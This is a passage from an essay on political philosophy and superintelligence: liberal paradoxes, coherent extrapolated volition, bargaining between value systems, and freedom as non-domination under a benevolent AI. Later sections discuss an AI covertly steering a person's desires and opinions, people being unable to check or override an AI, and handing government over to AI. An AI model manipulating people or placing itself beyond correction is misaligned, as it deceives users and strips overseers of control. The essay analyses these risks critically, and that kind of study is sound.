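Early critics accepted the theorem, as Sen noted in a reply to two of them, but disputed his definition of liberalism. The philosopher Allan Gibbard developed this kind of objection in 1974. If Prude has a right not to read the book, he can presumably agree to read it in return for something. In *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, Karni (1976) explains Gibbard's rule and its limits. Under the rule, a person waives a right if using it would let other people bring about an outcome he likes no better than the one he was trying to avoid.

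Prude is in this position. If he refuses the book, Lewd will read it, and Prude likes that even less than reading it himself. Prude's right therefore lapses while Lewd keeps his, which breaks the circle. Prude reads the book, and both of them prefer this to Lewd reading it.

The bargain would be unpleasant to enforce, because somebody would have to make Prude read the novel and check that Lewd wasn't reading it at home. A commenter at Crooked Timber objected that enforcing such a contract would be illiberal. No human court would want to enforce it, but a superintelligence could do so perfectly, which makes the objection more serious.

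Gibbard's rule also rewards bluffing. In an example that Karni takes from Gibbard, Edwin wants to stay single, but would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. Angelina wants to marry Edwin, but would rather stay single than marry the judge, who will go along with whatever she decides. If everyone is honest, Edwin uses his right to stay single. But suppose Angelina pretends that she will marry the judge if she can't have Edwin. If Edwin stayed single, she would then marry the judge, which is the outcome he likes least, so his right lapses and he has to marry her. He could also bluff, by claiming that he would rather see her marry the judge than marry her himself. Under the rule, she would then have to marry the judge unless she backed down. Karni points out that the result depends on the players' personalities, what they know and how they negotiate, which makes it hard to call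 just.

The rule also has the odd consequence that Edwin's freedom depends on an option nobody takes. If the judge leaves town, Edwin can stay single after all, even though Angelina never meant to marry the judge. This matters because a superintelligence would keep creating new options. It could tell that Angelina was bluffing, but she could make the threat real by signing a binding promise to marry the judge unless Edwin proposed.

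Non-domination, a stricter idea of freedom, does not avoid the paradox either. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, finds that a formal version of it is very similar to Sen's condition and leads to the same kind of contradiction.

### Acting only on what people would agree about

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, which he hoped would find agreement among people whose wishes conflict. An AI would predict what everyone alive would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and "had grown up farther together". It would then act only where the predicted wishes agreed.

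The AI would discard some of the wishes people actually have. Say Fred wants to kill Steve and thinks he has a good reason, but his real reason is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. The better man he wants to become would be horrified by the plan, so the AI wouldn't count the murder as something Fred wants.

Yudkowsky intended to weigh wishes by how strong and settled they are, as well as by how many people share them, so the wish of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and confused one of 60%. He also thought it should be easier to block a change than to make one. For example, if our far wiser selves would probably adore cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. By the end of the essay he was less sure that the first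 version should contain such rules, because they might make it too hard to improve.

The scheme's first output would be a decision about what should replace it. The replacement might be a constitution, a different AI or nothing at all. Yudkowsky wanted the scheme to be replaceable because programmers who wrote their own moral principles into an AI might make their mistakes permanent. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI should shut itself down safely.

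Yudkowsky included everyone partly so that people would have less reason to fight over whose values the AI received. He asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to get it right, and what advice they would give him. Neither side would agree to an AI that consulted only the other side's people, but both might accept one that consulted everybody.

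The scheme fails if wiser people would still disagree, and Forethought thinks they probably would. Even two people who came to believe that only pleasure matters might disagree about which experiences are most pleasant and what kinds of brain should have them. If there are no objective moral facts, nothing forces people towards the same answer, and if there are, the truth may seem so alien that people won't act on it. Past moral agreement is weak evidence that wiser people would agree, since some of it came from pressure. In 1890, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy after the US government had pressed the church to give it up.

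Those who can't consent also fit awkwardly into the scheme. A six-month-old baby doesn't want to become a human adult, so following only the baby's wishes could produce a very strange mind. Yudkowsky therefore wanted everyone else's wishes to protect the baby's development. Chimpanzees, and presumably digital minds, would get a say only if humanity gave them one.

The AI's conclusions would also be difficult to check. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 would have been horrified by some of its moral progress, including interracial marriage. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge" who could look at the outcome and stop it, but a judge from our time might also reject moral progress.

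The scheme would probably produce agreement on forbidding plagues and wars, but on little else. That agreement would be worth having, but it would not resolve the conflict between Prude and Lewd.

### Living apart

People who can't agree could live separately. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick asked readers to imagine that they could create any world they liked, including its inhabitants, who could then leave to create worlds of their own. A world with one king and many servants wouldn't last, because the servants would leave for somewhere better. Only worlds that nobody wants to leave would be stable. Nozick's real-world version is a society of many voluntary communities, each with its own rules.

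In Scott Alexander's essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), settlers with different values live on separate islands. A common government stops the islands from attacking each other and protects the right to leave. It also protects islands from unwanted outside influence, so a community that bans certain films can stop its neighbours from broadcasting them across the water.

Given a variety of people and enough room for them, both schemes produce a patchwork of communities. This could satisfy many people who want to live among others like themselves, especially if a superintelligence could build new habitats in space. It also reduces some conflicts over rank, because people can leave a community that looks down on them. Prude and Lewd can move to different islands, which is enough if Prude only wants to avoid indecent neighbours, but not if he can't bear the thought of Lewd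 reading the book anywhere.

Children are a harder problem, because they didn't choose the island where they were born. Both Nozick and Alexander thought that children must learn about other ways of life and be able to leave. Some parents would say that such lessons destroy the way of life they moved there to protect. Others might raise their children to be incapable of wanting to leave, which would be easier with a superintelligence's help. Animals can't ask to leave, and a digital mind can't leave its owner's computer unless somebody lets it. Whoever enforces the right to leave also has power over every island.

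### A much bigger pie

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, has described a future he calls Paretotopia, in which advanced AI makes nearly everyone much better off by their own standards. If rival groups all expect an enormous increase in wealth, they should end up agreeing to share it, because each group has a great deal to lose by fighting and little to gain from a larger share.

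Suppose two countries have one unit of wealth each, and each values every tenfold increase in its wealth equally. They can share any growth equally or fight over it. If they fight, the winner takes all the growth and the loser keeps what it has now. If total wealth is about to grow by 10%, sharing gives each country 1.1 units and winning gives 1.2. Fighting is worthwhile for a country with more than a 52% chance of winning. If total wealth is about to grow a thousandfold, sharing gives each country 1,000 units and winning gives 1,999. Fighting would then be worthwhile only for a country with more than a 91% chance of winning, even if the war did no damage.

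This works because each country values extra wealth less as it gets richer. A country that valued every unit of wealth equally would fight in both cases if its odds of winning were better than even, and one that mainly wanted to be ahead of its rival would gain nothing from an equal share. Forethought gives examples of people whose wants might never level off. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies, or want more shrines to himself.

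The behaviour of the very rich today doesn't suggest that wealth makes people generous. Forethought puts billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Drexler's argument doesn't depend on generosity, though, since a selfish country with modest wants would also choose to share.

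### Trading between value systems

People with different values can sometimes do better by trading than by sharing equally. In an example from the EA Forum Wiki's *Moral trade*, Greg cares most about animals and Paul cares most about poverty. If Paul stops eating meat in return for Greg's donations to a charity for the poor, both think the world has improved.

The same could happen on a much larger scale. Suppose Ana and Ben have to divide 20 billion galaxies. Ana wants a happy, ordinary civilisation, and one galaxy would give her 99% of the satisfaction she could get. Ben wants as many happy people as possible, so his satisfaction is proportional to the number of galaxies he has.

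| Outcome | Ana's satisfaction | Ben's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| They toss a coin for everything | 50% on average | 50% on average |
| They take half each | Almost 100% | 50% |
| Ana takes one galaxy and Ben the rest | 99% | Almost 100% |

Giving Ana one galaxy and Ben the rest leaves both of them much better off than a coin toss or an evenly matched war would. If they already own half each, Ana would lose about one percentage point by this division and Ben would gain almost 50. Ben would have to offer her something to agree, but a small favour should be enough. He could let her have the Milky Way, if she is fond of it, or promise to treat the digital minds in his galaxies well. Forethought describes a similar division in which most people turn the Milky Way into the kind of utopia they want and a minority with Ben's values gets everything else.

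Two people who always want more can't trade this way, but they may be able to use the same galaxies to satisfy both. Suppose one wants people to be blissful and the other wants them to be wise. If a single population could be 90% as blissful as the most blissful possible population and 90% as wise as the wisest, both would get 90% of what they wanted, instead of the 50% they would get by dividing the galaxies equally. Forethought calls this a hybrid good, and doubts that many exist for people with very exact, demanding aims.

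Forethought gives the example of two people who worship different gods. No hybrid would satisfy both, because nobody can devote the same act of worship to both gods. Either person might find it easier to trade with someone who cared mostly about nature, but the two could still leave each other to worship in peace. Trade fails completely if each thinks the other's worship is an abomination wherever it happens.

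Suppose Cara and Dev hold such views and have 100 galaxies to divide. Each scores +1 for every galaxy that worships the right god and −1 for every galaxy that worships the wrong one. Whatever Cara gains, Dev loses, so their scores always add up to zero and no division is better for both than any other. If the wrong worship counts as −2, an equal division gives each of them 50 − 100 = −50, and so does a coin toss on average. Both would do better if every galaxy were left empty, which scores 0, and that is the only bargain open to them.

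Few believers today want that, but some disagreements about AI have a similar form. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who think a great future must be recognisably human with people who think it must be radically different. The two sides could divide the galaxies if each only wanted room for its own kind of future. But if either thought the other's future was a tragedy wherever it happened, they would be in Cara and Dev's position.

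Bargaining also makes threats possible. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses, the animals suffer, and if he gives in, he has fewer resources for what he values. Either way, Bob would think the world would be better if Alice had never existed. Decent people are probably less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they own even if no threat is ever carried out.

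Even a few threats, if carried out, could ruin an otherwise good future. If carrying out threats used 1% of all resources, and each unit spent on suffering did 100 times as much harm as a unit spent well did good, the harm would slightly outweigh all the good. Superintelligent AIs could help people trade by writing contracts that nobody could break, but an unbreakable promise to do harm is also the most effective kind of threat. A law against threats would help, though Forethought isn't sure that everyone would accept one or that it would last.

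A majority could also ban what a minority values most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to today's bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which someone who values only pleasure might think are the best things money can buy. If only a few people hold power, there may be nobody among them to bargain for the right values. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives another reason to spread power widely. Suppose each of 1,000 people values a dollar spent on himself at 1 and a dollar that anyone spends on ending factory farming at 0.01. Acting alone, each would keep his dollar. If all of them gave, each would get 10 (1,000 × 0.01) instead of 1, so they would all gain from an agreement to give. A single ruler with the same values and all the money would have nobody to make the agreement with, and would spend the money on himself.

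### Answering contested questions

People bring some conflicts to an AI as questions. If people on both sides of the abortion debate ask the same AI about it, the AI can't settle the conflict by giving each side its own galaxy, and its answers may change how they vote. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, cites an experiment from early 2024 in which conversations with several chatbots that hadn't been told to persuade anyone made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden.

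Training an AI never to change anyone's mind would make things worse, because the AI would learn to stop people from changing their minds even for good reasons, and might hide facts or lie to do so. Stray instead proposes a rule called "maximum equal approval". It takes a set of possible answers and a survey in which people on each side say whether each answer fairly includes their view. It then picks the answer with the highest approval that all sides can reach equally. Suppose 90% of one side and 40% of the other approve of the first answer, 70% of both sides approve of the second, and 55% of both approve of the third. The rule picks the second, even though the first has more approval on one side.

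The rule's result depends on who counts as a side. If a small group rejected every answer that mentioned its opponents fairly, including it could force the AI to choose an answer that hardly anyone liked, but leaving it out would be a political decision. The rule also treats well-supported and poorly supported views alike as long as both have followers, so it suits disputes about values better than disputes about facts. Stray admits that the rule won't always give an ideal result, but considers it an essential democratic default when nothing more specific is known.

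Even a perfect answer under this rule wouldn't settle the dispute. Both sides might agree that the AI had described the abortion debate fairly and still want opposite laws. But each side would have less reason to fear that the AI was working for the other, which might make the losing side more willing to accept the result of a vote.

### Is moral disagreement a shortage of goods?

Critics say utopian writing assumes that people would stop arguing about how to live once everyone had enough. This criticism is fair to forecasts that stop at cheap energy and cured diseases, but less fair to Nozick and Forethought, who both assume that people will go on disagreeing. Drexler is somewhere in between. He is right that abundance makes it less attractive to fight over wealth, but that doesn't settle conflicts like Cara and Dev's, which was about something else.

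The critics can also overstate their case, because many disagreements that look moral are partly about facts or costs. Forethought notes that two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. A superintelligence could tell them who was right. It could also cure most of the painful diseases that lead people to ask for death, so far fewer families would face the question. But someone like Caroline, the heroine of *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, could be healthy after several centuries and still want to die. Her neighbours might think it monstrous to let her, even though nobody would be short of anything.

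## Can people be free under a power that could overrule them?

An AI strong enough to keep the peace between people who disagree could also overrule any of them. Ruth, a hypothetical woman, has lived for thirty years alongside a superintelligence that grants every safe wish. It cured her arthritis, built her a house by the sea and found her a choir. It has never refused her anything. It also runs the power grid, the factories and the police robots, so it could stop her from doing almost anything. Whether Ruth is free depends on what freedom means, and philosophers have at least three answers.

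### One life, three kinds of freedom

In a 1958 essay, Isaiah Berlin distinguished negative liberty, which is roughly what non-interference means here, from positive liberty, or self-mastery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) illustrates the difference with a driver who turns left and then right while nobody stops her from going another way. She is addicted to cigarettes and is racing to reach the tobacconist before it closes, though this will make her miss a train she badly wants to catch. She has negative liberty but lacks positive liberty, because she isn't in control of herself.

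Defenders of negative liberty usually say that a person is free when nobody would stop her from doing whatever she *might* want. Otherwise a slave could become free by wanting less. Ruth seems about as free as anyone has ever been, judged by non-interference, but her record proves less than it appears to because she may never have asked for anything the AI would refuse.

The AI could help or harm Ruth's self-mastery. If she wanted to give up smoking, it could remove the craving. If it had brought her cigarettes for thirty years because she kept asking, it would have left her in the same position as the driver. Berlin worried about somebody else taking charge of a person's self-mastery. Once we divide her into a higher self that reasons and a lower self that craves, an expert can claim to know what the higher self wants, force her to do it, and say this frees her. Berlin had the Soviet Union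 in mind. An AI that acted on people's informed wishes without asking them would have the same excuse, and it might really know what they wanted.

The philosopher Philip Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner revived a third idea of freedom, non-domination, from the republican tradition that began in ancient Rome. To the Romans, a slave was unfree because he depended on his master's will, however much the master let him do. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but chooses not to. The worker can say what he likes, but only with the employer's permission. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes Pettit's image of a free person as someone with open doors and "no doorkeeper who can close a door". Ruth has a doorkeeper, so by this standard she is unfree, even though it has treated her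 kindly for thirty years.

### The kindly-master argument

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow's *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) uses Pettit's idea of freedom to argue that being kept as pets would not be lucky. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People are free only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere in their choices.
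2. A superintelligence would have the power to interfere in people's choices.
3. People could not check this power, because a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to limit it.
4. Good will affects how an AI uses its power, but doesn't take the power away.
5. So people living with a superintelligence would be unfree, however kind it was.

Sparrow argues that an AI that interfered only in people's interests would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. He thinks people would also be unfree under an AI that asked them what they wanted and then carried it out. Citizens can be free under a government that listens to them, but only because they could ultimately overthrow it. He writes that "the pets of kind owners are still pets," and expects people to work at pleasing the AI as cats and dogs work at pleasing us. He thinks this loss of freedom is a strong reason to halt research that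 might produce a superintelligence.

The argument already assumes that the superintelligence means well, so better alignment wouldn't answer it. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) makes a similar point about AI systems in general. Good results can outweigh people's objections to being under someone's power, but those objections are fully resolved only if the right people use the power in the right way.

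People could try to limit the AI to medicine and logistics and keep love, art and politics for themselves. The essay *The Solved World* objects that if the AI decides which parts of life to leave alone, those parts are "enclosures", however large and comfortable. That seems right when the AI sets the areas aside, but it's less convincing when people have reserved them for themselves and could enlarge them.

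### How likely is the door to close?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend negative liberty, think they can explain what is bad about having a master without introducing a third kind of freedom. In their view, how free you are depends on how probable it is that somebody will stop you, now or later. A slave with a kind owner is less free than other people because the owner may sell him, die or lose his temper.

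They also count combinations of actions when measuring negative liberty. Say Ruth can criticise the AI in public and can get her roof mended, but the AI takes longer to mend its critics' roofs. Neither action is forbidden, but she can't criticise the AI and also have a dry house this winter, so she has less negative liberty. This explains much of what republicans dislike about flattering the powerful.

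Even a small yearly risk that the AI would become overbearing adds up. If the risk were 0.1% a year, the chance of it happening would be about 5% over 50 years and about 33% over the 400 years that people live in Banks's Culture. An AI that changed its mind could also take away everyone's options on the same day, whereas a street robber attacks one person at a time.

Republicans reply with the example of a kind husband in a society that lets husbands control their wives. He will almost certainly never stop his wife from taking a job, but she still needs his tolerance, and employers may treat her accordingly. *Preserving Republican Freedom* explains that republicans want protection against interference to be as probable as possible, so they don't object to probability as such. The AI may be very unlikely to interfere with Ruth, but if it tried, almost certainly no one could stop it.

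In practice, both sides should want a check on the AI, because nobody can be sure it will stay kind. They would disagree about an AI that was certain never to interfere. If freedom depends only on the probability of interference, Ruth would be free under such an AI, but Pettit would say she is still unfree because she depends on its will.

### Could anyone be free by this standard?

A well-known objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the political theorists Dowding and Simpson, is that republicans ask for the impossible. However strong you are, some group could overpower you if its members got together, and no police force can rule that out. Niko Kolodny makes a related complaint in *The Pecking Order* (2023). According to Icardi's *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, Kolodny thinks republicans are "Possibilist" because they treat the mere possibility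 of interference as domination. If everybody already dominates everybody else, a superintelligence takes away no freedom that people ever had.

Republicans have narrowed their standard in several ways to avoid this result. Pettit now asks only for adequate rather than absolute security, which people have when they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He calls this the eyeball test. Frank Lovett and Pettit argue that a crowd of strangers dominates nobody until its members know each other's intentions and have an obvious way to act together. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) describes Dorothea Gädeke's view, which takes the wider society into account. On her view, a mugger who could overpower a man in a park doesn't dominate him if the law would effectively punish the attack.

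None of these changes would restrain a superintelligence. It doesn't need accomplices, and no court could punish it against its will. Pettit notes that social pressure may be enough to restrain the rich, who dislike being snubbed, but a snub would restrain a superintelligence only if it already cared what people thought. The objection shows that nobody has perfect non-domination, but Ruth may still be worse off than a citizen whose most powerful neighbour is a billionaire.

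Sean Ingham and Lovett suggest that we can ignore the possibility that someone will interfere if learning for certain that he won't would change nothing important. Where everyone already expects husbands to leave their wives alone, learning that one particular husband is kind changes nothing, so his wife is free. If Ruth's neighbours learned for certain that the AI would never interfere, they might criticise it more openly and stop keeping a hidden generator as a precaution. If they would, the AI dominates them. If nobody would change anything, they might count as free, but critics reply that this test only checks whether interference is unlikely.

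Kolodny's view is more favourable to the AI. He thinks the central evil is subordination, or being ranked beneath another person. According to Pettit, Kolodny holds that only individual human beings can be ranked this way. A superintelligence could therefore have immense power over Ruth without making her anybody's inferior, although the people who gave it orders might make her inferior to them. Kolodny accepts that there may be something wrong with being subject to an alien power, but he finds inferiority more obviously objectionable.

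### Might a good master be worth having?

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people and asks whether that would be so bad. He points out that Sparrow's argument works equally well against God, who could interfere in anything and whom nobody could overthrow. Anyone who hopes that a good God exists must therefore reject one of the argument's premises.

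Luck rejects the assumption that people should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack every alien civilisation that might become a threat. An AI that could never act against people's interests would let them do it. Luck prefers an AI that could act against their interests and would stop them. He concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as they can be while something good can still stop them from doing terrible things. Interference has a downside, so this AI would leave alone a parent who scolded a child a little too harshly but would stop one who burned a child with a cigarette.

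These examples are persuasive, but in both the AI protects somebody else, so they don't show that it should be able to overrule Ruth about her own life. The parallel with God is also weaker than it looks, because the existence of a superintelligence, unlike God's, is up to people, and they would have to decide before they knew how good it was. Luck himself isn't confident that such an AI would be the right kind of master.

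Despain Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, denies that there could be a right kind of power to overrule people. He regards every person, group and AI as a coalition of competing wills, and he thinks any permanent peace between them leaves permanent losers who are right to object. He refuses in advance to consent to anyone's absolute power, however benevolent. His argument is a strong reason to distrust an AI that claims to speak for everyone. It is weaker against an AI that only stops murders, since few people want to live among unrestrained murderers, but that AI would need great power too.

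### Can an AI check itself?

Suppose the AI publishes ten rules that list everything it will refuse or prevent, and promises to follow them. Sparks and Jayaram give reasons to think this would make Ruth freer. They studied much simpler systems, such as cameras that issue traffic tickets and programs that decide who gets a loan. A police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" can let moods or favouritism decide whom to search, which can't happen when a program applies a fixed rule. Even rules that powerful people write to suit themselves are better than their whims, because everyone else can plan around the rules and has less need to flatter anybody.

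Sparks and Jayaram also argue that an automated system can't dominate people, because it isn't an agent and has no will of its own. Their argument is plausible for a traffic camera but not for a superintelligence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on domination, the usual republican view is that an agent is something that can act intentionally on its beliefs and desires. An AI that works out what Ruth wants and plans how to provide it seems to be an agent in this sense.

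If the AI can rewrite its ten rules whenever it likes, they do little to restrain it. But it might make itself unable to break them. Sparrow accepts that people could stay free if the AI were designed so that it could never want to act against their interests, but he doubts that anything so limited would be a real agent. Luck replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. So an AI that had made itself unable to break its rules might not dominate anybody.

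Ruth would still need evidence that the AI couldn't break its rules, and most of that evidence might come from the AI. The rules might also be mistaken. If nobody could change them, people would have to live with the mistake forever, and if only the AI could change them, people would depend on its will again. Somebody outside the AI must therefore be able to change the rules and make the AI follow the new ones. Sparks and Jayaram reach a similar conclusion about ordinary software. They argue that a bank's loan program just carries out the bankers' will unless citizens have equal influence over its rules, can challenge its decisions, and can all accept the reasons behind them.

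Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains why an outside check would be hard to maintain. Legislators can change a central bank's mandate because they understand enough to judge its performance. A formal right to override a superintelligence does little good if nobody can use it in practice. Better tools might let people see how the AI reasons, but its reasoning might still be beyond any human mind. People would then simultaneously lose the ability to follow its reasons, judge its performance and contest its decisions. Rost thinks better-designed institutions would not solve this problem, and that non-domination under a permanent gap in ability requires new political theory.

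The problem is smaller if the rules are simple. Ruth can't judge whether the AI's economic policy is wise, but she can tell whether it has locked her front door. If the AI had a short list of plain limits, people could notice when it broke one without understanding anything else about it. They would still need a way to reverse what it had done, and the off-switch game doesn't show that the AI would let them have one.

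### Better rules instead of a helping hand

In his 2009 essay *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky proposes that a powerful AI should improve the rules of the world and then leave individual lives alone. He got the idea from the law. Courts follow old decisions even when later judges know more, so that people can predict the law and make plans. On this view, the purpose of law is to give people a predictable place in which to improve their own futures, not to make the world perfect.

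He worries about help so thorough that your own choices stop affecting what happens to you. Suppose an AI wants you to have at least $1,000,000, predicts that you will earn $999,750, and gives you $250. The gift is small, but if you had earned less, the AI would have given you more, and you would still have ended up with $1,000,000. An AI that gave everyone a flat $1,000,000 would be far more generous but would control your life less, because every dollar you earned would still make a difference.

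| | You earn $999,750 | You earn $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI tops you up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The AI gives you $1,000,000 regardless | $1,999,750 | $1,500,000 |

Yudkowsky expects people to pray to anything that resembles a god. Nobody prays to gravity to spare an aeroplane, because gravity is the same for everyone and engineers have learned to use it. He suggests that a kinder world could have rules as stable as gravity and simple enough for people to understand. *31 Laws of Fun*, which briefly restates the proposal, says its success depends entirely on choosing good rules at the start.

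This doesn't fit easily with granting wishes, since people would pray to an AI that answers individual requests. The AI could still combine the two ideas for many goods. For example, it could offer a cure for Parkinson's disease to every patient on the same terms, and not adjust anyone's life beyond that. But it would have to turn down requests such as "make my novel a success".

A commenter on the essay doubted that the improved rules could be simple. If they were complicated enough to need an intelligence to run them, people would be living under an alien mind without even being able to talk to it. One reply was that the rules only have to be predictable. Judges reason in complicated ways, but other people think similarly enough to predict them. In a note to the essay, Yudkowsky concedes that modern legal systems do badly by his standard, because no one can know all the regulations. A superintelligence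 might also foresee what each person would do under every possible set of rules. It could then choose how Ruth's life would go by choosing the rules. Yudkowsky's principle forbids this, because he cares about how the AI reaches its decisions as well as what it does, but Ruth couldn't easily find out whether the AI was doing it. Stable rules would make her more nearly the author of her own life, but they wouldn't give her non-domination, because whatever set the rules might be able to change them.

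### Having a part that matters

Even an AI that never interfered might leave people with nothing important to do. In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky argues that this is the main fault of Banks's Culture. He objects to the Minds being the main characters, not to their meddling. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's first Narnia book, who gathers the army and defeats the White Witch while the four children who are supposed to be the heroes are "just along for the ride".

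Yudkowsky asks whether you would still want the Minds around if you could have the same health, wealth and long life without them. He would rather keep such minds out of the part of the world where people live, or else give future people emotions that let them live happily beside much greater minds. He hopes humans could gradually grow into Minds themselves. He also wants the first superintelligence not to be conscious, if possible, because creating a new kind of conscious mind can't be undone and might let a successor take humanity's place before people had chosen that.

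One commenter pointed out that even if most people increase their intelligence gradually, somebody among billions will want to do it as fast as possible and will soon overshadow everyone else. Stopping that person would require a limit on how intelligent people may become, which would seriously restrict their freedom. Another commenter thought the Culture needs its Minds to protect it from would-be conquerors. A night-watchman AI could do that and leave science, politics and exploration to people. It would take fewer important roles from them, but it would still take one of the largest, because humanity's survival would no longer depend on anything humans did.

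### Refusing people for their own good

Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good. Pettit regards it as a clear case of domination because the helper substitutes his own view of a person's interests for hers. The definition of a safe wish allows some paternalism, because it excludes irreversible harm that the asker would regret.

Declining to help someone is usually less serious than stopping her. If the AI won't build Ruth a rocket-powered sledge but lets her build one, she keeps the choice. She loses it if the AI controls every workshop and refuses to let her use one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar example of someone who can't afford a jacket. Nobody has forbidden her to have it, but the shopkeeper will stop her if she tries to take it without paying. Likewise, a refusal by the only supplier amounts to a ban, so the more an AI controls, the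 fewer private wishes it should refuse.

Refusing a wish is easiest to justify when the person has asked to be refused. Hamilton notes, quoting Pettit, that an alcoholic may thank you for locking up the drink. He stays in charge of the arrangement if he can cancel it, perhaps with a day's notice so that he can't do so during a craving.

It may also be right to stop someone who doesn't know what he is doing. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill allowed an officer to seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him. Mill's reason was that the man didn't want to fall into the river. A superintelligence would seldom have this excuse, because it could nearly always warn the man in time. If he heard the warning and still wanted to cross, it should let him.

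Children and people who are delirious need more protection. A superintelligence should use the ordinary human standard to judge who is competent to decide. If it compared people with itself, every adult might seem childish, and it would gradually come to treat everyone as a child as its abilities grew.

The hardest wishes to judge are those that an informed adult can never take back. Mill thought that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because the reason for respecting his choice is his freedom, and the sale would end it. By the same reasoning, an AI could refuse a man who asked it to make him permanently obedient. This reasoning may not extend to suicide. Death also ends all choices, but the obedient man would go on living under a decision he could no longer reconsider. If Caroline, who wanted to die in Williams's novel, had held to her wish through many years and repeated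 questioning, it would be hard to call a refusal protection. For wishes like hers, a long delay is easier to defend than a permanent refusal.

### Wishes the AI has shaped

Ruth's thirty years without a refusal would be little evidence that she was free if the AI had been choosing what she wanted. It could avoid refusing her by gradually talking her out of anything it would have refused. Pettit counts deception and manipulation as interference, so such an AI would have interfered with her constantly, although she never noticed.

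Hamilton argues that advertising and social media algorithms already shape people's thoughts and behaviour for their makers' benefit, while users have little power over them. People can change their behaviour even before any interference occurs. For example, a man buying an engagement ring may have to shop in a private browser window in case ring advertisements appear at home and spoil the surprise.

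Asking people how free they feel would not reveal the problem. *Freedom Is All We Need* proposes that superintelligences aim to make everyone feel as free as possible, perhaps by having people rate their freedom from 1 to 10. The post notes that an AI might find it easier to raise the ratings with drugs, brain implants or persuasion. It therefore adds a rule that the AI must always answer questions truthfully, but this would help only people who thought to ask.

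The philosopher John Christman offers a better test, based on how a person came to have a desire. The desire is her own, even if it is a desire to obey, if she knew about other reasonable options, could really have taken them, and weighed them rationally, but not if it came from manipulation or deceit. Ruth's love of choral singing would pass if the AI had told her honestly about several ways to spend her evenings, but not if it had hidden the political meetings.

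The AI could shape Ruth's opinions too. Suppose it wanted to change her mind about a tax and argued against her view whenever the subject came up, without telling her its aim. Every remark might be true, but because she didn't know the aim, she would have no reason to look for the other side.

An AI might also change people's opinions without anyone intending it to. In the experiment that Stray cites, chatbots slightly shifted people's voting intentions even though nobody had told the chatbots to persuade anyone.

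Open persuasion can leave a person free. Someone who hears an honest argument, knows that its purpose is to persuade her, and changes her mind has passed most of Christman's test. Persuasion is more worrying if the arguments are misleading, or if one AI is making them to everybody.

A superintelligence might argue better than today's chatbots, and it would know each person far more intimately. It could also influence people without arguing. For example, the AI that found Ruth her choir could also have decided which other groups she never heard about.

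## How much control would be handed over, and could it be taken back?

The AI that chose Ruth's choir might also come to run her country's courts, taxes and army. Her private choices would then depend partly on whether anyone could remove it. In the autumn of 2026 this became a public dispute about handover, the idea that humans should deliberately give AI systems authority over some or all collective decisions. After any such transfer, the premise of restraint holds only if the AI goes on leaving people's lives to them, perhaps for centuries, and nobody turns it to other ends. People would have to judge the AI correctly before handing over power, unless they could take that power back when something went wrong.

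### Governing people or replacing them

Scott Alexander, who proposed the archipelago of separate communities, defended handover as plausible in *Against Against Handover* (October 2026) and complained that critics confuse it with successionism. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, successionists want AI to rule the Earth even if it tramples on human interests, while handoverists put human interests first and think that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve those interests best. Almost everyone in AI safety rejects successionism.

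Successionism has supporters. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an essay by Ginevra Davis that calls humans a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then makes way for a larger one. Elon Musk has used the same word, though Teslo says Musk first became interested in AI to oppose the successionism of Google's co-founder Larry Page. A handoverist would dislike Davis's future as much as anyone would, because it would leave no humans to benefit.

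Alexander argues for handing control to an AI by treating the state as a service provider. People want it to keep the streets safe, settle disputes and pay pensions on time. If an AI could do all this better than officials, it is hard to see why humans should keep the jobs.

That is convincing for much of what governments do, since nobody loses any freedom when software renews a passport. But a state also decides who may have a passport, and it can send the police to people who ignore its decisions. Citizens are more like a firm's owners than its customers. Owners can let a manager run everything and still own the firm, as long as they can sack him. Similarly, a country could automate every ministry without handing over full control if its voters could still dismiss the AI and run the ministries some other way.

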